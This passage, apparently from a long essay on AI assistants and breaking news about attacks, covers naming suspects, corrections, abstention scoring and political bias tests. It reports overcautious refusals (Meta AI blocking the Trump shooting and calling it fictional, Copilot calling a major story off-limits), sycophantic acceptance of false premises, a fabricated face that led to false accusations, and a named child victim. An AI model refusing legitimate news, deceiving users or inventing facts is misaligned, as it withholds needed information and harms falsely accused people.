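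An assistant can take a middle course more easily than a front page can. It can write "the gunman" by default and give a name the police have published when the user asks for it or when naming him clears somebody else. It can describe in neutral words what investigators think a manifesto shows, without quoting its slogans or linking to it. New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the BSA, asks broadcasters in its *Guidance Note on Reporting on Terrorism* to check footage for cues aimed at extremists, instructional content and clips filmed from the attacker's viewpoint. An assistant should take the most care with instructional content, because a user who has read one sentence about how a man got a rifle past security can keep asking until the assistant has explained it step by step.

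### The broadcasters' checklist for assistants

The codes leave some faults out because few human reporters commit them. Yezza and colleagues wrote their toolkit for assistants, using examples from the European broadcasters' study. In their view a good answer to a news question has four parts:

- **Accuracy:** names, numbers, dates, places and quotations are right and up to date.
- **Context:** the answer includes what the user needs to understand the event, and conveys how certain each statement is.
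- **Opinion and fact:** the user can tell them apart and see whose opinion it is.
- **Sourcing:** key claims have suitable sources that the user can open and check.

They then list 38 ways an assistant can fail, 14 of them in sourcing. An assistant may give no source, or cite a page that is out of date, satirical or poorly edited. The cited page may not contain the claim, and the link may lead to a paywall, a home page or an address that never existed. The assistant may credit an outlet without linking to it, or wrongly claim that an outlet has published nothing on the subject.

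Overconfidence is a separate type of error, in which an answer's tone suggests more certainty than the facts allow. One of the listed reasoning errors, treating a lack of coverage as a denial, seems especially likely after an attack. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Most questions about an unfolding event have no published answer yet, so an assistant that reasons this way would keep making the same mistake.

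Journalistic ethics covers libel and the naming of victims. ChatGPT named a young victim when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked it about the charges against the athletics coach Gjert Ingebrigtsen. Norwegian outlets had generally left the name out because of the victim's age. Checking for accuracy would not catch this error, since the name was presumably right. An assistant must also decide which country's customs to follow, because American newsrooms often publish names that Nordic ones withhold, and a search can find both. For a child or a victim, it should follow the strictest practice among the outlets closest to the event, because those outlets know best who could be hurt and the user rarely needs the name.

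The toolkit covers news in general, so it has no entry on telling families first or on imitation. For an unfolding tragedy, a company would need to add both from the journalists' codes.

### Corrections

Under the Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code, journalists should correct mistakes "promptly and prominently" and explain the correction. Norwegian editors should also apologise when the error warrants it. A newspaper can change the article and add a note where later readers will see it, but an assistant may have repeated a mistake in thousands of private chats, worded differently in each, and the company may not know which ones contain it.

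A reply bot's operator can do more because the bot's answers are public. The operator can post a correction under each wrong reply and mark or remove the original. Correcting only one thread, as Grok sometimes did when users complained, leaves the wrong replies in other threads unchanged.

The codes also protect people who are not readers. Under the Norwegian code, anyone facing a serious accusation should, if possible, have the chance to reply at the same time. An assistant can't phone the accused person, but it can look for a denial they have already published and include it. If they have had no chance to speak, that is one more reason to leave the accusation out. They also need somewhere to complain. Only the person who received an answer can use the thumbs-down button under it, and someone falsely named in a stranger's chat may never see the answer. Newspapers usually publish an address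 for complaints. A company whose assistant answers questions about killings should do the same, and should have a person handling those complaints at all hours, because a false name can spread overnight.

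## When should an assistant answer, hedge or decline?

Most questions about an unfolding event involve several claims, and an assistant usually does best to treat each one separately. It can state what the police have confirmed, attribute uncertain claims to their sources, and withhold only claims that would do serious harm if wrong. If it refused to discuss an attack at all, it would avoid naming the wrong man as the attacker but could not tell people that police have closed the station.

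### Is it safer to say nothing?

By 2024, AI companies had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, Axios reported. A year later, the chatbots in NewsGuard's test no longer declined any questions, but they repeated more false claims. NewsGuard concluded that "eschewing caution has had a real cost".

The case for declining is strongest in the first hour, when a search may find more rumour than reporting. A refusal spreads no falsehood, gives nobody a screenshot to pass off as confirmation, and needs no correction later. It also does most people little harm, since somebody reading about Ostrand from another country can wait until morning.

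A passenger on a train to Ostrand needs to know immediately that police have closed the station and want people to stay away. Police announce such things early, and an assistant can safely repeat them. If it refuses to discuss the event at all, it withholds these announcements along with the rumours.

People who get no answer will also look elsewhere, and may find something worse. In the comparison Huo describes, search engines did worse than chatbots, even though a search counted as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information. Search engines may do better on breaking news, because Google often puts news headlines first, but people who turn to social media instead will see the rumours directly.

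Blocks can also stay in place long after reliable reports exist. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists refusing legitimate news questions as a failure. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients in a small town, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits, even though the case had been one of Norway's biggest news stories for at least a year.

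### Meta AI and the shooting of Donald Trump

On July 13, 2024, a gunman wounded Donald Trump and killed a spectator at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Meta programmed its assistant, Meta AI, to give a generic reply instead of answering questions about the shooting. Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president of global policy, explained on July 30 in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company wanted to avoid giving wrong answers (Kaplan, 2024). He wrote that chatbots are unreliable on breaking news, and that the early confusion included claims that the attack had never happened.

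Cercone and Swann (2024) describe users' exchanges with Meta AI about the shooting in an article for PolitiFact. In a screenshot posted on July 28, Meta AI declined to discuss the shooting because it didn't "always have access to the most up-to-date information". The same user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a detailed answer that covered her announcement on July 21. Meta AI evidently had information about an event eight days after the shooting, so its explanation was hard to believe. When another user asked why it had so much on Harris and nothing on the shooting, it replied that the attempt on Trump's life was "a fictional event".

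Širovnik (2024) quotes a user who accused Mark Zuckerberg of working with Google to erase the assassination attempt from history. Google's search box had also failed to suggest the shooting as people typed, because the company's built-in protections on political violence were out of date. Trump told his supporters to "go after Meta and Google". Experts who spoke to PolitiFact did not believe that either company was deliberately favouring a candidate.

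Kaplan's account is believable on the main point, since he admitted that Meta had blocked the answers on purpose and should have updated them sooner. A Meta spokesperson had earlier described the replies only as "incomplete, inconsistent, or out of date", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rails against Big Tech censoring information about assassination attempt*. But Kaplan gave no dates for the block and said only that the wrong answers occurred in "a small number of cases". Three PolitiFact staff members tried the questions on July 29 and 30 and all got summaries of the shooting, so the fix seems to have reached some users by then.

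Kaplan blamed the denials on hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, which he called an industry-wide problem. ChatGPT had also told *Business Insider* that there was no evidence of an attempt on Trump's life, so a model could deny the shooting without a block. But the block probably contributed to the "fictional event" exchange. The user asked about a gap that Meta had created, and since the model had nothing to explain the gap, it made up a reason.

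The block also lasted too long. The FBI named the gunman within a day, yet Meta AI was apparently still refusing two weeks later. Even on the first evening, Meta could have used a fixed reply saying that a gunman had shot and wounded Trump, that early reports were unreliable, and that the assistant was therefore not answering further questions for now. Users are much less likely to mistake a refusal for a denial when it confirms the event and gives the real reason for refusing.

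### A rule for when to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of scoring answers that makes the choice between guessing and declining explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 stated in the test's instructions.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

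p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If p is the assistant's confidence and t is the threshold, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Declining scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is above 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore better only when the assistant's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
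|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | +0.50 |

At 70% confidence and a threshold of 0.5, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 1, or +0.4, so the assistant should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2.0, so the assistant should decline. The top row is ordinary exam marking, which deducts nothing for a wrong answer. The 70% figure is realistic because the chatbots tested by Suzgun and colleagues were right about that often when they had no answer options to choose from.

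The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer gives it −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for the newer model.

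Models don't always judge well when to decline. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time, telling them before each question how errors would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model's own confidence is therefore a poor test of whether to name a suspect, and it is safer to rely on something the model can check, such as whether police have published the name.

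### Different thresholds in one answer

How much harm a mistake does depends on the claim. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. After an attack, a single question raises claims that would do very different amounts of harm if wrong, so an assistant needs several confidence thresholds within one answer.

Once police have confirmed the shooting at Ostrand, the assistant can be almost certain that it happened and should say so without hedging. The death toll is less certain, so the assistant should attribute it to a source. An hour after the shooting, "two people died" may have only a small chance of matching the final count, but "the hospital says two people died there" is very likely true.

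Attributing a claim to its source is not enough when the claim names a suspect, because even a hedged accusation can harm that person. The assistant has to be confident enough that the accusation is true, not just that somebody has made it.

The rule also needs a penalty for declining, because silence can harm people who need safety information. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and silence loses c points. Answering is then better than silence when p, the probability of being right, is above (L − c)/(L + 1). If a false warning to avoid a street loses 1 point because it causes a wasted detour, and silence about a real danger loses half a point, the assistant should pass on the warning at any confidence above 25%. It should still say where the warning came from. Leaving out an unconfirmed name does most users almost no harm, so the threshold for names hardly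 changes.

No calculation can determine how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Kalai and colleagues accept thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the instructions state them, because the real harm of an error varies with the question and the people affected. That is good enough for a test, but a company that sets the threshold t at 0.9 for naming suspects has decided that nine correct early names make up for one false accusation. At 0.99, it takes ninety-nine. Either figure is a value judgement, and the person harmed by a mistake is usually a stranger who never used the assistant. The higher figure is easier to defend, though even that may be too low.

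An assistant can also answer part of a question while rejecting what it assumes. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with 100 questions about recent news, each altered to contain something false, and added the option "insufficient information to answer". One question was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people. The BBC had described the victims as six friends and three guides, but the question asked who the six survivors were. A chatbot that applied the BBC's description to the survivors would have listed dead people as alive.

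Grok 4 answered 70% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 only 19%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The researchers argue that noticing a false detail helps even when the final answer is wrong, because it alerts the user to a problem in the question. The sample was small and in English only.

### One attack at three times

Suppose the resident of Ostrand asks who shot those people, how many are dead, and why the anarchists did it.

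**After one hour,** police have issued one statement, at 6:40 p.m. A local broadcaster has the central hospital's count from 6:55. Many posts blame anarchists, and one names a man and shows his photo.

> There has been a shooting at Ostrand's main station. Police have closed it and are asking people to stay away while they search the building. The central hospital told a local broadcaster at 6:55 p.m. that two people had died there, and the number may rise. Police have not said who fired or why, and I found no reliable report linking anarchists to the attack. Police plan another statement at eight.

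The first sentence has no hedge because police have confirmed the shooting. The safety instruction comes next because it is the part a reader may need to act on. The answer gives the toll with its source and time because the number will probably change. It addresses the anarchists because the resident assumed they were guilty, but it includes only what the search found, since nobody can yet rule them out. It doesn't mention the man in the photo, whom the resident hasn't asked about. The last sentence gives the resident a time to check again.

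**Six hours after the attack**, police have held an 11:30 p.m. news conference, and a national newspaper has named the arrested man, citing an unnamed officer. Somebody has posted a message claiming responsibility for the attack on behalf of an anarchist group, and police say they are examining it. The broadcaster's early story still appears near the top of the search results.

> Five people have died and eleven are injured, police said at 11:30 p.m. That replaces the hospital's early count of two. Police have arrested a man and say they are not looking for anyone else. They have not named him or given a motive. Someone posted a message online claiming responsibility for the attack on behalf of an anarchist group, but police have not said whether it is genuine. The station is still closed.

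The assistant corrects the old figure openly because the resident has already read it. It withholds the man's name even though a newspaper has printed it, because the newspaper relied on one unnamed officer and the public doesn't need his name to stay safe while he is in custody. If the resident asked about the name directly, the assistant could say that police had not confirmed it.

Whether to mention the online message is harder to decide, because groups sometimes claim attacks they had nothing to do with, as Islamic State did after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. But the resident has asked about anarchists twice, and police have now commented on the message publicly, so leaving it out could look like hiding it. A company that required more evidence before blaming a group might reasonably omit it.

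After three days, prosecutors have charged a man and published the charges. Police have given a final toll and announced that the anarchist message was a hoax. Newspapers are speculating about the man's mental health.

> Seven people died in the attack. Prosecutors have charged Ivo Sandrel, 41, with their murders, and he has not yet entered a plea. Prosecutors have not stated a motive, but the charges quote messages in which he threatened the railway company, which had dismissed him. There is no sign that anarchists were involved. Police said yesterday that the message claiming the attack for an anarchist group was a hoax.

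The assistant now states the toll without a hedge and links to the police statement. It gives the name because the resident asked who did it and prosecutors have made it public, but it says "charged" because no court has convicted him. If local newsrooms were still withholding the name, the assistant would too. It reports the threats as evidence in the charges without calling them the motive, and leaves out the speculation about his health. It still hedges mildly by saying there is "no sign" of anarchist involvement, because a hoax message doesn't prove that no anarchist helped him.

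### Hedges that mislead

If an assistant writes "seven people reportedly died" three days after an attack, it casts doubt on a number that nobody disputes. When every sentence carries the same kind of warning, readers can't tell which warnings matter. It is better to say specifically what is still unknown, such as the motive.

A caveat at the end of an answer often comes too late. If an assistant names a suspect in the first line and says in the last that reports are unconfirmed, someone who skims the answer or sees a screenshot of the top half will get only the accusation. NewsGuard's rule that a warning doesn't excuse repeating a false claim is a sensible standard for naming people. For less harmful claims, the qualifier should go in the same sentence as the claim.

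Hedges can also go out of date. According to the toolkit, Copilot wrote in June 2025 that two NASA astronauts were "expected to return to Earth in February", although they were already back. "Expected" was a careful word when the source was published, but by June the answer was wrong. An assistant should check the date of any source that says police "are searching" or a patient "is in critical condition" before repeating it in the present tense.

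The worst hedge is to treat a confirmed death as disputed, as Grok did with Charlie Kirk's. Assistants should be careful before a death is confirmed, because a false report can reach the person's family. Once the hospital, the police or the family has announced the death, the assistant should state it plainly and mention false posts claiming that the person is alive only if the user asks about them.

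### When search is off or finds nothing

An assistant without search has almost no basis for answering questions about an event that happened today. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested without search got about 57% of multiple-choice questions right. That accuracy averages +0.14 points per question under the scoring rule at a threshold of 0.5, and −3.3 at 0.9. They would score lower without answer options.

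Declining is then the right choice, provided the assistant says why:

> I can't look up current news in this chat, so I can't tell you whether this has happened. I suggest checking the police website or a local broadcaster for updates. If you are in danger, I'd urge you to call the emergency number. If you paste in a report, I can help you see what it confirms.

This answer doesn't suggest that the user is mistaken, whereas ChatGPT's reply about the capture of Maduro began "That didn't happen", as the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

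The more time has passed since a reported event, the more an empty search counts against the report. Suppose a user's report of an attack on a major station has a 50% chance of being true, and that ten minutes after a real attack, a search would find news of it only 20% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the chance that the report is true to about 44%. A day later, a search would find a real attack perhaps 99% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the chance from 50% to about 1%. The assistant should say when it searched, and in the first minutes it should add that news of a real attack might not have reached the web yet.

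A search may also miss reports that exist. When NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity replied that NRK had no coverage of the subject, but then supplied search results that included NRK's pages. "I found no reports" is therefore safer than "there are no reports". Before saying either, the assistant should search again with different words, including the place's local name and terms in the local language.

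Sometimes a search finds only posts from people who say they heard shots at a station. The assistant can report that several people describe gunfire there and that it has found no confirmation from police or news outlets. It should suggest that anyone nearby keep away until police have said more. It should not call the posts a hoax, because the first true reports of an attack usually look like this too.

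## How should an assistant answer when the question assigns political blame?

An assistant should correct what is false in the question, answer the factual part, and leave the political judgement to the user. It should also require equally strong evidence whichever side the user accuses. In 2026 tests, chatbots usually rejected lies that fact-checkers had already exposed. They did worse with subtle errors, and their answers on political topics often leaned to one side.

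### Four ways to assign blame

People who suspect anarchists of the shooting at Ostrand station might raise this with an assistant in several ways, and each needs a different answer.

The question "Why did the anarchists attack the station?" rests on a premise that is false, or at least not established. The assistant should say so in its first sentence and then report what police have said about the attacker. If it instead describes anarchists' grievances against the railway, it implies that the accusation is true.

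When a user asks, "Did he do it because he hates the government?", the motive may be unproved even if the attacker's identity is certain. A man with extreme views may still shoot people because he lost his job. The assistant can describe the evidence investigators have released and say whether they have drawn a conclusion from it. A message in which the attacker explains himself is much better evidence of motive than his party registration.

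When asked after a shooting, "Why are anarchists so violent?" blames all anarchists for one man's attack. Even if the gunman was an anarchist, his attack shows almost nothing about how many anarchists are violent. The user may still honestly want to know how often anarchists attack people, so the assistant doesn't need to scold them. It should answer with figures and explain what the researchers counted.

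A user who asks "Shouldn't the government ban anarchist groups now?" is drawing a policy conclusion from the event. Facts alone can't settle whether a ban is right, because people weigh safety and freedom of association differently. The assistant can set out the best arguments for and against a ban, and point out which of them depend on facts that police are still gathering. If the gunman belonged to no group, for instance, a ban on groups would probably not have stopped him. The assistant should not tell the user that it is too soon to discuss politics, because that is itself a political position.

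People often combine an accusation with a demand. Someone who asks why the government won't ban the anarchists who did this is both blaming anarchists and calling for a ban. The assistant should address the accusation first, since the demand depends on it.

A simple check is to replace the anarchists with nationalists and see whether the answer changes in anything except the names.

### How well do assistants spot a false premise?

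The most detailed evidence comes from 100 questions about US and Canadian news that Suzgun and colleagues altered to include a false claim. One asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", the think tank that published the plan. The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the plan. A chatbot that accepted the question's premise would attribute an opponent's estimate to the plan's publisher.

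The four chatbots in this experiment chose the right answer 88% to 96% of the time on unaltered questions from the same four days, but 19% to 70% of the time on the altered ones, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Chatbot | False details noticed | Altered questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
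| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok was better at answering correctly than at noticing falsehoods, while Gemini and Claude were better at noticing them. The researchers think Grok's searches often found the correct facts even when it didn't point out the false one. Claude often spotted the falsehood but then failed to find the right fact or picked a wrong option anyway.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. According to a note to one of the paper's charts, an answer is correct only if the chatbot abstains by choosing "insufficient information to answer". A chatbot could explain that the 53% came from a different organisation, choose 53%, and be marked wrong. In an ordinary conversation, that explanation would be a good answer. So the right-hand column may understate how much Gemini and Claude would have helped someone who read their explanations.

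GPT-5's result is harder to excuse because it accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers describe a kind of sycophancy that begins with the search, when the chatbot assumes the user's version of events is true and looks for material that fits it. An assistant that searched for "anarchists Ostrand attack motive" would mostly find posts by people who already blamed anarchists. Searching for the attack in neutral words first should reduce this risk, though the researchers did not test that.

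The experiment was small, covered only English, and used models that their makers have since replaced. The researchers treat the scores as suggestive. The false details were also subtle, such as a wrong organisation or survivors in place of victims. Political accusations tend to be cruder, and somebody usually checks the ones that spread widely enough.

In mid-July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested that easier case. As Huo describes, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, with web access. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the false premise.

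On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, examined the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots left a story entirely unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

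Some answers put their correction too late. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the magazine *Le Point* and gave the details. *Le Point* had never published the story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did say it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do not excuse the paragraphs above them.

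Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair, since 15 stories chosen for being false can't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. But context is a weaker defense when the question accuses somebody, because a reader who sees "the anarchists were protesting about fares" at the top has no reason to read on to the paragraph that corrects it.

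Three-quarters is also probably too optimistic for the first hours of an attack. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the test, and Wack's research found that AI tools give more false information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

### When the government's account is the disputed claim

In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot three people in Minneapolis, two of them fatally. Each time, federal officials quickly gave an account that blamed the person shot, and other evidence contradicted at least part of it.

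On January 7 an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in her car. Within hours the Department of Homeland Security said that she had tried to run agents over and called this domestic terrorism. President Trump wrote that she had run over the agent. Bystanders' videos showed the agent walking after he fired. The city's mayor, who had watched one of the videos, rejected in crude terms the claim that the agent had fired in self-defence. People who studied the footage still disagreed about whether the car had touched the agent and how much of its path he could see.

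On January 24, Border Patrol agents shot Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. The department said he had approached agents with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him. Videos showed him holding a phone. In one, an agent seemed to take a gun from Pretti's waist just before the first shot. Pretti owned the gun, and the city's police chief said he was believed to have a permit for it.

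On January 14, between the two killings, an agent wounded a Venezuelan man. The department accused the man of attacking the agent with a shovel or broom handle. Federal prosecutors dropped the charges in February because new evidence contradicted the allegations, and the head of ICE said two officers appeared to have made untruthful statements.

Somebody who asked an assistant "Why did ICE murder her?" and somebody who asked "Why did that terrorist try to kill an agent?" should have received the same facts. "Murder" is a legal conclusion and "terrorist" a claim about motive, and nobody had established either. In Pretti's case, a fair answer the next day might have been:

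> Federal officials say Alex Pretti approached agents with a handgun and resisted when they tried to disarm him. Bystander videos show a phone in his hand, and in one an agent appears to take a gun from him before the first shot. Officials have not released video that shows him threatening anyone with the gun. Investigators have not decided whether the shooting was lawful.

The answer attributes the official account to the government, then describes what anyone can see in the footage. Reporting only that "accounts differ" would have been neutral but left out the best evidence. Reporting only the official account because it came from the government would have been worse.

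State prosecutors obtained key evidence about both deaths only in July, according to the Associated Press' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026). In *Minneapolis ICE shootings*, Blume (2026) reported for the local station FOX 9 that the investigations were still far from over on October 1. An assistant that used the word "murder" in January would have stated a conclusion that the courts still had not reached more than eight months later.

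False AI images added to the confusion. The agent who shot Good wore a mask, and users on X asked Grok to remove it. Grok made up a face, and people attached a name to the agent and accused men with that name, including the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting. After Pretti's death, an AI-sharpened video still in which one agent had no head spread so widely that Senator Dick Durbin displayed it in the Senate. His office said it had not realised the picture was altered.

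An assistant should refuse to sharpen disputed footage, just as it should refuse to sharpen police photos of suspects. Pretti's supporters had real video supporting their account, but a picture with obvious errors gave doubters a reason to dismiss the rest of the evidence. Nobody seems to have published a systematic record of what assistants told people in private chats about the three shootings.

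### The argument over the motive for Kirk's killing

Once the confusion over who shot Charlie Kirk ended, people began to argue about the motive. *'It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident'*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, accused chatbots of blaming the wrong side. Its reporters had asked several chatbots to name a recent US assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology". Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT all named Kirk's, though ChatGPT added that investigators had not confirmed an explicitly right-wing motive.

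Court records don't support the right-wing label. In messages that prosecutors filed, the accused, Tyler Robinson, allegedly told his partner he'd had "enough" of Kirk's hatred and that some hate "can't be negotiated out". Investigators found anti-fascist phrases on bullet casings. Robinson's mother told police that he had moved to the left. This is the prosecution's evidence, and no court had yet tested it, but an assistant could have reported it accurately once prosecutors published the charges, six days after the killing.

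Gemini's answer to the Washington Free Beacon also included the claim that some researchers had identified Kirk's killing in September as the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident of the first half of 2025. Because September is in the second half of the year, Gemini had probably applied a finding about an earlier attack to Kirk's killing, which is the same kind of error as naming the wrong person in a summary.

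The question made a mistake likely, because it assumed that there had been a recent right-wing assassination, and Kirk's was the most famous recent killing. One such answer would therefore be weak evidence of political bias. ChatGPT's answer to the opposite question is stronger evidence. It found no clear recent assassination with a left-wing motive. It excluded Kirk's because investigators had not confirmed such a motive, even though it offered the same killing as a right-wing example with the same caveat.

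The complaint is limited because the article reports single answers, Google said its engineers could not reproduce Gemini's, and Perplexity gave an accurate answer after the reporters contacted it. The article also shows how much an answer depends on definitions when the question is about a whole movement rather than one attacker. Chatbots told its reporters that left-wing violence was "exceptionally rare" compared with right-wing violence. The article cited a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that left-wing attacks outnumbered right-wing ones in 2025 for the first time in three decades.

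The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because one covers decades and the other covers part of a single year. The study also ended before Kirk's death and did not classify several attacks by opponents of Israel as left-wing. An assistant asked which side is more violent should give the count, the period, the definition used, and whether the count is of attacks or deaths, all of which the answer "exceptionally rare" left out.

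### Tests of even-handedness

AI companies also test for political bias by comparing answers to opposite questions, as the Free Beacon did informally. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It worded questions in five ways, ranging from charged liberal to neutral to charged conservative. A language model then graded the answers for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and covering only one side.

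OpenAI's models were close to objective on neutral questions and least objective on charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. The company reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer a question about a political killing, because most questions people ask it aren't about politics.

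The next month, Anthropic released its own test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Both companies designed their own tests and used their own models as judges, though Anthropic's test placed two competitors slightly above Claude.

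An outside test in 2026 had less favorable results. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company graded 12,542 answers for neutrality, accuracy and sources, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. On election questions, all of Claude's failures that leaned either way leaned left.

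These ratios don't show how often each chatbot gave slanted answers. A model with 17 slanted answers could have the same 16-to-1 ratio as a model with 1,700. The AI judges also disagreed with the company's panel of experts 14% of the time, and what counted as a lean depended on the panel's idea of neutrality. But random grading errors would not push Grok one way and the other three the opposite way, so some of the difference is probably real.

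Claude could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on Forum AI's because Anthropic compared two answers with each other, while Forum AI judged each answer alone. Two answers can be equally long, helpful and polite even if both assume one side's view of the facts. Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it. A comparison of ChatGPT's two answers might well find them balanced, though each user would only have heard their own opinion repeated.

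None of these tests was designed for an attack that happened this morning. OpenAI's test left out web search, which supplies nearly everything an assistant knows about such an event. The method of opposite questions also needs changing. If one user asks for evidence that Kirk's killer was left-wing and another asks for evidence that he was right-wing, accurate answers will differ because the evidence for each claim differs. An assistant that gave both users equally good cases would be wrong. Answers that named an innocent suspect from each party would also be balanced, even though both were false.

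A better test would compare events. A tester could describe two fictional attacks, one on a left-wing politician and one on a right-wing politician, with identical police statements, rumours and evidence about the attacker. The assistant should use words such as "extremist" equally readily in both cases, name a motive at the same stage and give the same caveats. The killings of Kirk and of Melissa Hortman, the Democratic legislator shot in Minnesota three months earlier, can't be used as the pair because the evidence about the two accused men is so different.

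People on both sides already distrust assistants. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes conservatives who object to the ideological bias of mainstream chatbots and liberals who worry about the political ties of Silicon Valley executives. If ChatGPT leans left and Grok leans right, both groups have a point, and complaints from both sides aren't the sign of balance that companies sometimes take them to be.

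### Sources that hide their side

An assistant can word an answer neutrally and still take it from a source with a political purpose. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT cited such sites when NPR asked it about close races for the US House of Representatives. Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's answers, about half of those in the test, cited at least one article from these sites.

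One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about a single Democratic candidate. When NPR asked ChatGPT who in the district cared about affordability, it listed that candidate first and linked to the Beacon as its source. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

Republicans have built similar sites. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identified at least six, all run by the group One Nation in states with important Senate races. One site's web address was registered in March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, which made it look older than it was. The article came from a tool that generates dummy content. Popular Information traced the sites through their advertising disclosures, which an assistant could also check if it had access to them.

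These sites were written for an election, but a site that already looks like the local paper would also help somebody assign blame after an attack in the same town. The invented hero of Bondi Beach came from a site of that kind. Before relying on an unfamiliar outlet, an assistant should look for a named owner, named staff and stories about more than one subject. If it can't find them, it should leave the site out of an answer about blame, unless the site is itself part of the story. In that case, the assistant can cite it and say that nobody knows who runs it.

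An assistant should also say when a source has a known interest in the issue. In the Forum AI study, about 15% of answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, as did 35% of those on foreign policy. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited an online ammunition shop's blog. Many users will ask about gun laws after a mass shooting, and a few words beside the link are enough to tell them that the figures come from someone who sells ammunition or campaigns against it.

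### Can balance mislead, and can a correction be partisan?

Giving each side equal space can make a weak claim look stronger than it is. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of the global warming articles they sampled from four leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing to the warming. In a 2016 experiment, Derek Koehler told people how many economists on a panel agreed with various claims. When he also showed them one comment from each side, people saw less difference between claims that nearly all the economists accepted and claims on which the economists were split, even though they still had the numbers.

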